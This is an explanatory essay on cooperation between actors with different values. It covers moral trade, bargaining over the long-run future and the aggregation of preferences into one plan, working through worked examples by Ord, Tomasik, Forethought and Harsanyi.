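# Cooperating with actors whose values differ: whether to accept a utopian offer that would replace one's own values

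## What does it mean to cooperate with someone whose values differ?

Cooperation between actors with different values is studied in moral philosophy and in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The actors may be people, groups or other agents. They want different things for their own sake, but could still do better by agreeing than by working against each other. *Moral cooperation*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines such cooperation as groups with different moral views acting together for mutual benefit. *Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) uses the word for both ordinary decency towards others and a willingness to compromise with people who hold different values. The two often go together, but a polite person may still refuse every compromise.

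In most of the deals this literature discusses, each side keeps its values and gets more of what it wants. In a stranger kind of deal, one side changes its values in return for a life that the proposer describes as much better, perhaps close to utopia. Before deciding whether anyone should accept such a deal, it helps to know what people disagree about when their values differ.

### Facts, values and utility functions

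The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the difference with a couple, Smith and Jones. Smith believes their anniversary is in June and Jones believes it is in July. They disagree in belief, and a marriage certificate would settle the matter. When they decide to dine out, Smith wants a restaurant with music and Jones wants a quiet one. They now disagree in attitude, and a document can't settle the matter because neither of them has made a mistake.

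Real disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union asks for higher wages and the company refuses, the two may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns. Even if an accountant settled every figure to both sides' satisfaction, the union might still want the raise and the company might still not want to pay it. Stevenson concluded from cases like this that moral disputes are fundamentally disagreements in attitude. Philosophers who believe in moral facts reject that conclusion, but we can study cooperation without settling the question. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) leaves it open, arguing that people can gain from trade whether their moral differences are more like differences in belief or in desire.

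Conflicts of fact and conflicts of value have different remedies. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) argues that facts are the same for everyone, so another person's belief is evidence about them, and two reasonable people who compare notes should move closer together. Wants don't converge in this way, since Smith's liking for music gives Jones no reason to like it. Tomasik therefore expects conflicts of value to outlast conflicts of fact, although he grants that many present-day conflicts are partly, and sometimes mainly, about facts. It helps to check which kind of conflict one is in before bargaining.

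Theorists often describe what an actor wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, higher for outcomes the actor prefers. Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* gives the example of someone who scores no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. The scores show how strong the preferences are as well as their order. This person would rather have vanilla for certain (5) than an even chance of chocolate or nothing (an average of 4), but would give up the vanilla if the chance of chocolate were 70 percent (5.6). Doubling all the scores, or adding five to each, would not change these choices.

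Utility measures how strongly people want something, such as ice cream, compared with other things. It is not a separate thing that they want instead of the ice cream. It also has little to do with utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that people should promote everyone's well-being, because a utility function can describe the preferences of a selfish person as well as those of an altruist.

Two people can have identical utility scores and still feel very differently about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two travellers who both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Both are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, so on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75 from each. Yet one traveller may find Amsterdam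 a living hell and Cardiff a dream come true, while the other finds Amsterdam bad and Cardiff only somewhat less bad. Anyone who wants to add up their utilities must first decide how a unit on one person's scale compares with a unit on the other's, and preferences alone don't settle that.

### Trade, merger and conversion

If Smith and Jones cannot agree on dinner, each will stay at home and eat a sandwich. This outcome is their disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Ord calls it the default. It limits what they will freely accept, since neither has a reason to agree to an evening they like less than staying at home. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off, each judged by their own values. Any agreement that Smith and Jones would both freely choose over the default must be a Pareto improvement on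 it.

They could trade by going to the place with music tonight and the quiet place next Friday. Each changes what they do but not what they like. Ord's moral trades have the same form. In one, Victoria, who cares most about animals, starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who cares most about poverty, becomes a vegetarian, though he still thinks that animals do not matter morally.

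They could also merge their aims. Smith and Jones each give every restaurant in town a mark out of ten, add the marks, and always go wherever the total is highest. The winner might be a place with a pianist in the far room, which was nobody's first choice. They no longer take turns, because they now choose every Friday by a single objective built from both their tastes. There are several competing formulas for weighting the marks. Tomasik describes both arrangements on a larger scale, for factions that want to settle the universe. The factions could each take a separate region, which is a trade, or send one agreed "compromise payload" everywhere, which is much closer to a merger.

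Smith then thinks of a hypnotist in town who can make Jones love loud music. The two would never disagree about dinner again, and Jones would enjoy the evenings more than any quiet meal so far. This is a conversion, an agreement or imposition that changes what a party values. Stevenson remarked that a disagreement like theirs ends when both wish to go to the same place, and the hypnotist would bring that about.

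Whether Jones gains is much less clear. The deal is splendid by the tastes Jones will have afterwards, but by Jones's current tastes it means a lifetime of noisy restaurants and the loss of any wish to escape them. The Pareto test requires judging Jones's outcome by Jones's own values, but Jones has different values before and after the hypnosis, and they lead to opposite conclusions. The dispute over utopian offers centers on conversion because a trade or a merger doesn't raise this difficulty, since everyone can judge the result by the values they started with.

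Many people wouldn't much mind a change in their dinner preferences, and might even let a hypnotist make it. They object when the values matter more. Tomasik repeats a well-known example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, which he doesn't want now. How contented he would be afterwards doesn't affect his decision.

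Not every change of values is an injury. Tomasik notes that many people are glad to be persuaded by evidence and careful argument, and object only to underhand methods such as smears and ominous music. He also imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. Joe's opponents could offer him something he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, in exchange for letting them persuade him. Tomasik thinks this could be a good bargain for Joe because Joe's side has poor prospects anyway. If Joe's side had been likely to win, the same bargain would have been terrible by his original values.

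These boundaries are also not fixed, because a party that agrees to a trade or a merger can end up converted years later without anyone having proposed it. Ord suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a deal may in time become more compassionate, drawing on Aristotle's idea that people acquire virtues by practising them. Tomasik observes that people who adopt a compromise for practical reasons sometimes come to regard it as right in itself.

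### Two rival booths

Even a good agreement is worth little if each side does better by breaking it. Game theorists study this problem through the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two arrested bank robbers to testify against each other. Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) sets the same game at a university fair.

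Two clubs have booths at a fair. One promotes Emacs and the other Vi, rival text editors for programmers, and each club believes the other's editor does harm. A club can spend an hour on common work, such as publicity and refreshments, which brings ten sign-ups to each club, or on its own booth, which brings fifteen sign-ups to that club alone. Because each club regrets its rival's success, it subtracts half a point for every sign-up the other gains.

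If both clubs help with the common work, each gets 20 sign-ups and scores 20 − 10 = 10 points. If neither helps, each gets 15 sign-ups and scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points. If only Vi helps, Emacs gets 25 sign-ups and scores 25 − 5 = 20 points, while Vi gets 10 sign-ups and scores 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 points. The table lists Emacs's points first and Vi's second.

| | Vi helps | Vi works on its own booth |
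|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

If Vi helps with the common work, Emacs gets 10 points by helping and 20 by not helping. If Vi does not help, Emacs gets −2.5 by helping and 7.5 by not helping. In either case Emacs gets 10 points more by not helping, so it does not need to guess what Vi will do. Vi faces the same choice. Both clubs therefore polish their own booths and get 7.5 points each, although they would have gotten 10 each if both had helped. A club that skips the common work raises its own score by 10 points and lowers its rival's by 12.5, so when both skip it, each loses 2.5 overall.

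Moving both clubs from 7.5 to 10 would be a Pareto improvement, but then moving one to 20 and the other to −2.5 would not, because the second club would be worse off.

Tomasik notes that the sign-up numbers alone already form a prisoner's dilemma, and the clubs' hostility makes it worse. Without the half-point deduction, each club would gain 5 points from mutual help and could gain another 5 by not helping while the other still did. With the deduction, the gain from mutual help falls to 2.5 points and the extra gain from not helping rises to 10. Mutual help yields no gain only if each club counts a rival's sign-up as a full point lost, so that their aims are exact opposites. Short of that, even people who think each other's work harmful have something to gain by cooperating.

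The trap does not depend on selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the payoffs can stand for any goals, and that people who each pursue their goals rationally may all achieve less than they could have. In Ord's example, nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not harm anyone's reputation. Under most forms of consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, a follower should then break the deal once the other side has done its part. A penalty for breaking it, or the prospect of another fair next year, would give the follower a reason to keep it.

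Game theorists call failing to cooperate with the other player "defecting". In disputes about values, the word needs a slightly wider meaning that covers both taking the benefit of others' cooperation while withholding one's own and imposing an outcome by force or deceit. The Emacs club defects if it promises to help and then spends the hour on its booth, but not if it believes that Vi is harmful or tells visitors so. Jones can also turn down the hypnotist and go home to the sandwich without defecting against anyone.

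### Why the long-run future is different

A bad choice of restaurant spoils one evening, whereas Tomasik's larger examples concern control of everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. In one, two factions race to build the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and the winner uses it to enforce its values on everything within that reach. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma played once, though with many smaller chances to cooperate along the way.

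Such a victory, or a negotiated settlement, could produce lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nothing can displace it. Tomasik doubts that any bargain would hold forever, because complex, learning machines would have to preserve their goals for billions of years, which he considers very hard. His doubt is reasonable but only partly reassuring, because an arrangement that lasted a thousand years would still be irreversible for everyone who lived under it. Tomasik also thinks that the easiest time to divide up the universe is before the first spacecraft leave, but people would then be choosing when they know least about their options.

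Most of the people who will live with the agreement cannot sign it, because they do not exist yet. Ord acknowledges that a trade can please both parties and still be bad for people who had no part in it. Few outsiders are affected when two friends choose a restaurant, but outsiders are nearly everyone affected when two factions settle the long-run future. A Pareto improvement for the signatories may not be one once these people are counted. Even their later approval would not settle whether the agreement was good for them, because it may shape what they come to value. People who grow up under it may praise it as sincerely as Jones would praise the band after being hypnotized.

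## What can each side gain by compromising over the long-run future?

The argument for settling the long-run future by agreement is easiest to follow in deals between two people, where it is clear what each side gives up and gains. Ord defines moral trade as trade that becomes possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to donate more to fight poverty if her friend Paul gives up meat. Before the deal, Victoria gives about $100 a year to fight poverty and doesn't care enough about the cause to give much more, while Paul gives it a tenth of his income. Paul likes many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mostly for convenience. By changing his diet, he brings several hundred dollars a year to the poor, which he considers well worth the bother. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals, since two people have now given up meat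 instead of one.

Paul is merely indifferent to animals, so Victoria's success doesn't harm anything he cares about morally. In Ord's other main case, the two people are on opposite sides. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and her co-worker Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out and suggests that they both give to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both admire. They agree, because each would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 go to each side of the fight.

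The trade can work even if the planned gifts are unequal or the two donors disagree about whose campaigners are better. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, which would leave him $9,000 for gun control. Or suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then regards the two $1,000 gifts together as equivalent to one $500 gift to their own side. They should still take the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

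Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both parties. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects. They would get far more done as a team, but each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. They could alternate if the chance came every week. If it comes only once, they can toss a coin, because each might rather have an even chance of the team working on their project than work alone. They could also pick one project, and its owner could redirect some charitable giving to the other person's cause.

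Trust is a bigger obstacle. Victoria can ask Paul whether he is still a vegetarian, but she can't check whether he would have become one anyway, and Paul may not know either. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust and thinks contract law can't solve it. Plain cheating is easier to deter, for instance with a deposit that a party forfeits by breaking the deal. Moral trades between strangers have worked, at least for votes. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in close states with supporters of a major-party candidate in safe ones, so that each could vote for the other's candidate where that vote would do more good. A later site, Repledge, would have cancelled Republican donations against Democratic ones and sent the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade.

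### A bargain in place of a fight

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to control of everything a civilisation could reach. He imagines two factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each faction values its own victory at 100 and its defeat at 0, so at even odds each has an expected value of 50 from the race.

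The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the large animals don't depend on. They would keep some of everything for the sake of diversity, and add robot animals and simulated landscapes with as little suffering as possible. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as total victory. Both sides would then get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average. The gain depends on which animals the welfarists choose. If the ecologists cared equally about every animal, losing 60 percent of them would leave a score of 40, and they would prefer the race, with its average of 50.

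Compromise can work even if neither side respects the other's aims. But each will insist on at least what it expects to get by fighting on, so strong factions get more than weak ones. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with common ideas of fairness and sees no way around it.

An example with three possible futures shows when a deal is acceptable. Suppose humans are competing with a side that wants only to maximise pleasure. In future X, human civilisation continues with its friendships, arts and ambitions. In future Y, all available resources go into minds that do nothing but feel constant bliss. In future Z, a civilisation keeps much of the friendship, art and ambition of X, and its members also feel intense pleasure nearly all the time.

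| Future | Value to humans | Value to the pleasure side |
|---|---|---|
| X: human civilisation | 1 | 0 |
| Y: bliss and nothing else | 0 | 1 |
| Z: hybrid | 0.7 | 0.8 |

These numbers work like the ice cream scores, so humans would be indifferent between getting Z for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of X and a 30 percent chance of Y.

If the two sides fight at even odds, each expects 0.5, so both prefer Z, which gives humans 0.7 and the pleasure side 0.8. Humans accept Z only while their chance of winning is below 70 percent, and the pleasure side only while its own chance is below 80 percent. If either side has a 90 percent chance of winning, it expects 0.9 from a fight and refuses Z, even though the weaker side expects only 0.1 and would much prefer Z.

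So far we have assumed that the fight destroys nothing of value. Suppose instead that it destroys 15 percent of what the winner would otherwise get. The stronger side then expects 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 from fighting. If that is the pleasure side, it prefers Z, which it values at 0.8. If it is the humans, they still refuse, because Z is worth only 0.7 to them. They would accept Z only if they expected the fight to destroy more than about 22 percent.

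A side that refuses Z may still accept another deal, such as a weighted version of Ord's coin toss. A pleasure side with a 90 percent chance of winning could offer a lottery with a 60 percent chance of Y and a 40 percent chance of Z. It would expect 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 it expects from fighting. Humans would expect 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, nearly three times the 0.1 they expect from fighting. Dividing territory in the same proportions might work as well. Choosing among the many possible deals requires a theory of bargaining.

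If some deal nearly always beats fighting, it is puzzling that anyone fights. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer to negotiate. Two evenly matched bull seals could likewise split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury. Rivals may fight because they disagree about the odds, and each may gain by exaggerating its strength. If humans believe they have a 75 percent chance of winning and the pleasure side believes it has an 85 percent chance, both will refuse Z, even though their chances can't total more than 100 percent. Some people also treat certain values as sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money to concede on a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may concede if the other side also concedes on something it holds sacred.

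### When the gains are large and when they vanish

The gains are largest when a side can get most of what it wants from a small share of the resources. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. She may have almost no chance of winning the whole future, but a deal could give her the copy while taking very little from everyone else. He compares such a deal to insurance, because she gives up a tiny chance of vast resources in exchange for near certainty of getting what matters most to her.

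The same effect appears in a weaker form between the ecologists and the welfarists. Tomasik illustrates it with a curve on which the ecologists' score is 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' score. When the welfarists go from 0 to 20, the ecologists drop only from 100 to 96, because they give up the animals they value least. When the welfarists go from 80 to 100, the ecologists drop from 36 to 0. Early concessions lower a side's score only a little, so a good compromise has both sides make them.

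Groups can also gain from compromise when they want things in different places or at different times. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine a majority with fairly ordinary ideals and a minority of total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of well-being. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants, even if the utilitarians began with very little power. Groups could also trade because one is more patient than the other, or more willing to gamble on distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy.

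Hybrids such as Z use the same resources for both sides at once, whereas the Milky Way deal keeps the two groups apart. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society that is both very blissful and very wise. Whether a good hybrid exists depends on the details of what each side wants. In an example of Tomasik's, one agent wants as many staples as possible and another as many paperclips. If someone designs staples that can hold paperclips inside them, the staple-maker can offer paperclips without giving up any staples.

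Without such a design, the two sides gain almost nothing by compromising. Suppose the paperclip-maker has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight against the staple-maker, and each values resources in strict proportion to their amount. Tomasik points out that both are then indifferent between fighting and dividing everything two to one. By agreeing to divide, they save only what the fight would have destroyed. The same is true in the example with humans and the pleasure side if Z is impossible and each side wants every galaxy. An even split is then worth 0.5 to each, the same as an even fight.

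Such appetites may become more common as people grow richer, because most people's desire for food and comfort tapers off as they get more. A person with a million times today's wealth would spend most of it on desires that do not taper off. Forethought warns that these need not be altruistic. Someone might like owning galaxies, as others like owning stamps. Similar views can also leave less room for trade than dissimilar ones. If two people care most about worship but worship different gods, they have no shared activity to settle on, and either could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist.

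An agent whose satisfaction grows faster than its resources can expect to gain more by fighting than by compromising. Tomasik imagines one that wants to build a single happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Using all available matter M would give it M², so an even chance of winning is worth M²/2. A guaranteed half of the matter is worth only (M/2)² = M²/4, so the agent would rather fight than accept an equal split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

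### Helping without a contract

People with different values often affect one another without an enforceable agreement. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a rule of thumb for these cases, under which people should help another value system when they can help it a lot by giving up little, and should forgo a small benefit when that would spare it serious harm. The rule applies more strongly to powerful groups and stops applying to groups that defect against them.

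Most of his reasons concern how cooperating benefits the person who does it. People who want different things usually meet again, and they tend to be grateful for help and repay it even when they don't have to. A reputation for fairness reaches people you haven't met, and each act of cooperation strengthens a habit that protects everyone. He adds that you might someday come to share the views you now reject, and would then be glad you hadn't trampled on them. He presents these as several weak arguments rather than one decisive one.

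Most of these reasons to cooperate fail if nobody can see what you do. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that harming other value systems in secret is still not all right, because secrets get out and people sense insincerity, though it admits that there may be "a little bit of faith" in this. The rule is also weakest where a decent person might most want it, for groups that have no power and no prospect of gaining any. They can't return a favour, so they must depend on the habit of cooperation and on other people's doubts about their own views.

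If favours were certain to be returned, you should do any favour whose benefit to the other side exceeds your loss. The other side could make up your loss, and you could share the remaining gain. In practice some favours go unnoticed or unreturned, so the benefit has to exceed the loss by a wider margin. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay applies this to space settlement. People who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept others' wish to settle other worlds, provided the settlers work harder to prevent suffering there. The settlers should put more effort into making settlement humane than into making it more likely.

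### Would trade lead to a near-best future?

Ord responds to the worry about outsiders by arguing that trades will often be good by the outsiders' standards too. If people of all views trade, he thinks, the harms are very unlikely to outweigh the gains. This response is weaker for the long-run future, since people who don't exist yet can't trade. Ord also worries that people may behave badly to get paid to stop. For example, a man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to give it up. This could reduce the gains from trade, but Ord expects people to stop making such offers if they believe the offers do more harm than good.

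Ord also worries that, if there is an objectively correct morality, a trade could be bad by its standards even though both parties approve. He thinks this unlikely on the whole, because people's moral views probably cluster somewhere near the truth. If their views instead tended away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, and we would have bigger problems than trade.

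Forethought is less reassured, because it assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A civilisation could then come fairly close to the moral truth and still miss most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on the correct morality and act on it. They think a near-best future is more likely to come about through a minority doing so and then trading with everyone else.

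If a modest share of resources would achieve nearly everything the correct view recommends, the minority who hold it could probably get that share through trade. If the correct view instead values every additional galaxy as much as the last, the minority has little to gain from trading with others who want every galaxy for something else, and ends up with roughly the share it started with. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of the people with such unlimited wants is ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people with unlimited wants. Even if all the altruists held the correct view, 1 percent of the universe would be far from a near-best future.

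Advanced AI might remove some ordinary barriers to trade. Forethought expects it could make contracts unbreakable and find bargains that people would overlook. But trade could still fail for political reasons. If a few people hold all the power, there may be no one to bargain for the correct moral view. A majority could also ban something that matters little to it but a lot to a minority. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of Forethought's argument, compares this to the ban on the drug MDMA in most rich countries, which some hedonists might regard as a ban on the best experience money can buy.

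Timing matters too, because people who would settle for comfort and security today might demand much more once they had both and wanted galaxies as well. A group may also threaten to create what others hate unless it gets concessions. Forethought thinks that if even a small share of resources went into carrying out such threats, the damage could cancel out most of the good on any view that weighs bad things more heavily than good ones.

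MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its possible value. He raised that to 5 to 10 percent because of the case for trade and partial agreement. These figures are his personal estimates, and Forethought's summary sets aside the risk of futures full of suffering when it defends the higher one. MacAskill regards trade as the best hope for a near-best future, but he still expects the future to fall far short of that.

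### Goods that everyone values a little

A hybrid between two equal sides can at most double each side's score, because each can already get half of its ideal without any trade. Z raises the humans' score by a factor of 1.4 and the pleasure side's by 1.6. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred parties would have to find one future that was nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published in February 2026, describes a kind of agreement that avoids this limit.

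A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that many people might be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but not otherwise. In *Moral public goods* (2020), the researcher Paul Christiano imagined nobles who would each gain from a heavy tax on all of them, because each values the good done with the others' money more than the tax he pays.

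Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which only they value, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1. Acting alone, everyone chooses copies and scores 1,000. If they all choose the shared good, each scores a million. Everyone gains without becoming less selfish, because each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of something they value slightly.

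The number of people matters as much as their generosity. In a larger version of the example, Forethought imagines 10 billion people with a total of $100 trillion. Each person wants some basic comforts and values a dollar's worth of their own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good.

| Who decides | Spent on basics | Spent on copies | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
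| One dictator | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, each separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the shared good. That is enough to outweigh even this degree of selfishness, but it would not be enough with fewer than 5 billion people.

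Each person would do even better, though, if only the others paid. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but then one person who refuses or forgets can block it. If 90 percent is enough, each person has a reason to hope that others will make up the 90 percent. An appendix to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calculates that such a contract has about a one in three chance of taking effect with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 percent as much as their own copies. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001 percent as much as their own copies, the chance is only 0.001 percent, even though each would get $900 worth of benefit for $1.

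Better predictions of who will sign might help, but they would also tempt people who expect such a contract to alter themselves in advance so that they no longer care about the shared good. The organisers would see no point in asking someone who had done this to pay, and the others would fund what that person used to want. Forethought points out that everyone has the same incentive, so everyone might give up the value and nobody would fund the good.

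Forethought prefers to spread power widely and to keep a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Forethought also considers agents who can't communicate but reason alike, so that each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. If such an agent keeps its money, it should expect the others to keep theirs too. This works only if the agents accept that reasoning and their choices really are linked.

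The case for spreading power depends on what people's preferences are like. Today, people who learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. Forethought acknowledges that if people set aside a fixed share for good causes, coordination won't persuade them to give more. If each person's private wants are strong but quickly satisfied, a dictator may even spend more on the shared good than a crowd would, because only one person's wants have to be met first. People might also cooperate on shared goals that are bad, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly or keeping vast stretches of space as empty nature reserves, when they would have done more good by spending the money on themselves.

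## How can two sets of values be combined into one plan?

When two sides merge their aims, as Smith and Jones did by adding their restaurant marks, they give a single objective to one planner, which may be a person, an institution or a machine. They have to list the possible outcomes, score each one, decide how much weight each side's scores get, and find the outcome with the highest total.

Adding the marks needs a justification, because Smith and Jones could instead have multiplied them or picked the restaurant whose lower mark was highest. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it.

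### Why the planner has to add

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from a few assumptions:

- Each party ranks all lotteries over the outcomes consistently enough for a utility function to describe its preferences.
- The planner does so too.
- Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.
- The planner respects unanimity. If every party is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. If at least one party prefers an option and no party prefers the alternative, the planner prefers it as well.

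In the example with humans and the pleasure side, the theorem then says that

planner's utility = a × humans' utility + b × pleasure side's utility,

where a and b are positive weights. A constant may come on top, but it never affects a choice.

To see why, recall that humans value X at 1, Y at 0 and the hybrid Z at 0.7, while the pleasure side values them at 0, 1 and 0.8. Suppose each side values a fourth future, W, at 0.5. A fair coin toss between X and Y is also worth 0.5 to each side, so both are indifferent between W and the toss. By unanimity the planner must be indifferent too, so the planner's score for W must be exactly halfway between the scores for X and Y.

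The same reasoning applies to any two options between which both humans and the pleasure side are indifferent, so the planner's score can depend only on the two sides' expected utilities. Because the planner values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, a pair of utilities halfway between two other pairs must get a score halfway between theirs. Only weighted sums always meet this condition. A product, for example, would give W a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 but give X and Y 0 each, so a planner who used it would prefer W to the coin toss although neither side does.

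Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the planner violates unanimity only slightly, the planner's utility stays close to a weighted sum, with a gap of at most half the size of the violation allowed.

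A critic can still reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Together they rule out a planner who prefers W when neither party does, but a planner who cares about equality might prefer it because it guarantees both sides something, while the coin toss always leaves one side with nothing. Peitler and Schlag mention work by Yves Sprumont that doesn't require the planner to follow the usual rules for ranking lotteries and derives an egalitarian formula instead.

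Negotiators can also arrive at a weighted sum without imagining a planner who has preferences. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who choose a plan for a machine that will act for both, and who may pick among plans by lottery. On a graph with the humans' utility on the horizontal axis and the pleasure side's utility on the vertical axis, the lotteries over X, Y and Z fill a triangle. The plans that can't be improved for both sides lie on the edges from X to Z and from Z to Y. At any point on these edges, a straight line can touch the triangle without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a ratio of weights, and the plan at that point has the highest weighted sum under that ratio.

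### The missing weights

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their size, and everything the two sides are likely to argue about depends on the weights. Suppose the humans' weight stays at 1.

| Pleasure side's weight | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | X |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Z |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.7 | Y |
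| 100 | 1 | 100 | 80.7 | Y |

The weight of 100 might come from a head count. If there are a hundred pleasure-seeking minds for every human and each mind counts equally, Y beats Z by 100 to 80.7, and nothing that humans value is left. Y would also win with only four pleasure-seekers for every human, because Z has the highest total only when the pleasure side's weight is between 0.375 and 3.5 times the humans' weight.

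Every row of the table satisfies unanimity. Critch points out that even a machine that serves the first player and ignores the second is Pareto optimal, because no change would help the second player without hurting the first.

The sum gives an even harsher result when there is no good hybrid. If each side values galaxies in strict proportion to their number, each galaxy adds most to the total when it goes to the side with the larger weight, so a side with 51 percent of the weight gets every galaxy.

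The obvious remedy, giving both sides equal weight, means little until someone fixes the size of a unit. Humans could multiply all their scores by ten without changing any of their choices. With "equal" weights, the totals would then be 10 for X, 7.8 for Z and 1 for Y, so humans would get everything they want. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that a theorem like Harsanyi's can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of utility has a meaning.

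The same paper proposes averaging the parties' choices instead of their utilities, so no common scale is needed. The planner chooses each option with a probability that is a weighted average of the probabilities with which the parties would choose it. In our example, humans would always choose X and the pleasure side would always choose Y, so with equal weights the planner would choose each with probability one half. Both sides would do better with Z, but the planner never picks it because it is neither side's first choice.

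### Putting both sides on one scale

If the parties want to add their utilities, they need a rule for putting them on a common scale. A common rule scores each party's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, and the scores for X, Y and Z already follow it. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule, with equal weights for everyone, by adding two kinds of assumption to Harsanyi's. One requires the planner to ignore who holds which preferences, and the other limits which of the available information may affect the ranking.

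The result still depends on which outcomes are considered when setting the best and worst points of each person's scale. Peitler and Schlag discuss a case about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two options, each of the four scores the first option at 1 and the second at 0, so the extra toys win by four points to one. If the scale also covers conceivable futures in which one of the other children dies, having one toy fewer barely lowers each of the four children's scores, and the cure wins by nearly five points to four.

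Measuring everything in money doesn't avoid the problem. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. With separate prices of $20 for students and $35 for adults, students gain $10,000 beyond what they pay and adults gain $61,250. A single price of $30 would give students $2,500 and adults $80,000. Counted in dollars, the single price is better, by $82,500 to $71,250, but this count favours adults because they are willing to pay more. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's gain by the most it could have gained if the product were sold at cost. By this measure, separate prices are better, because the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to about 0.33.

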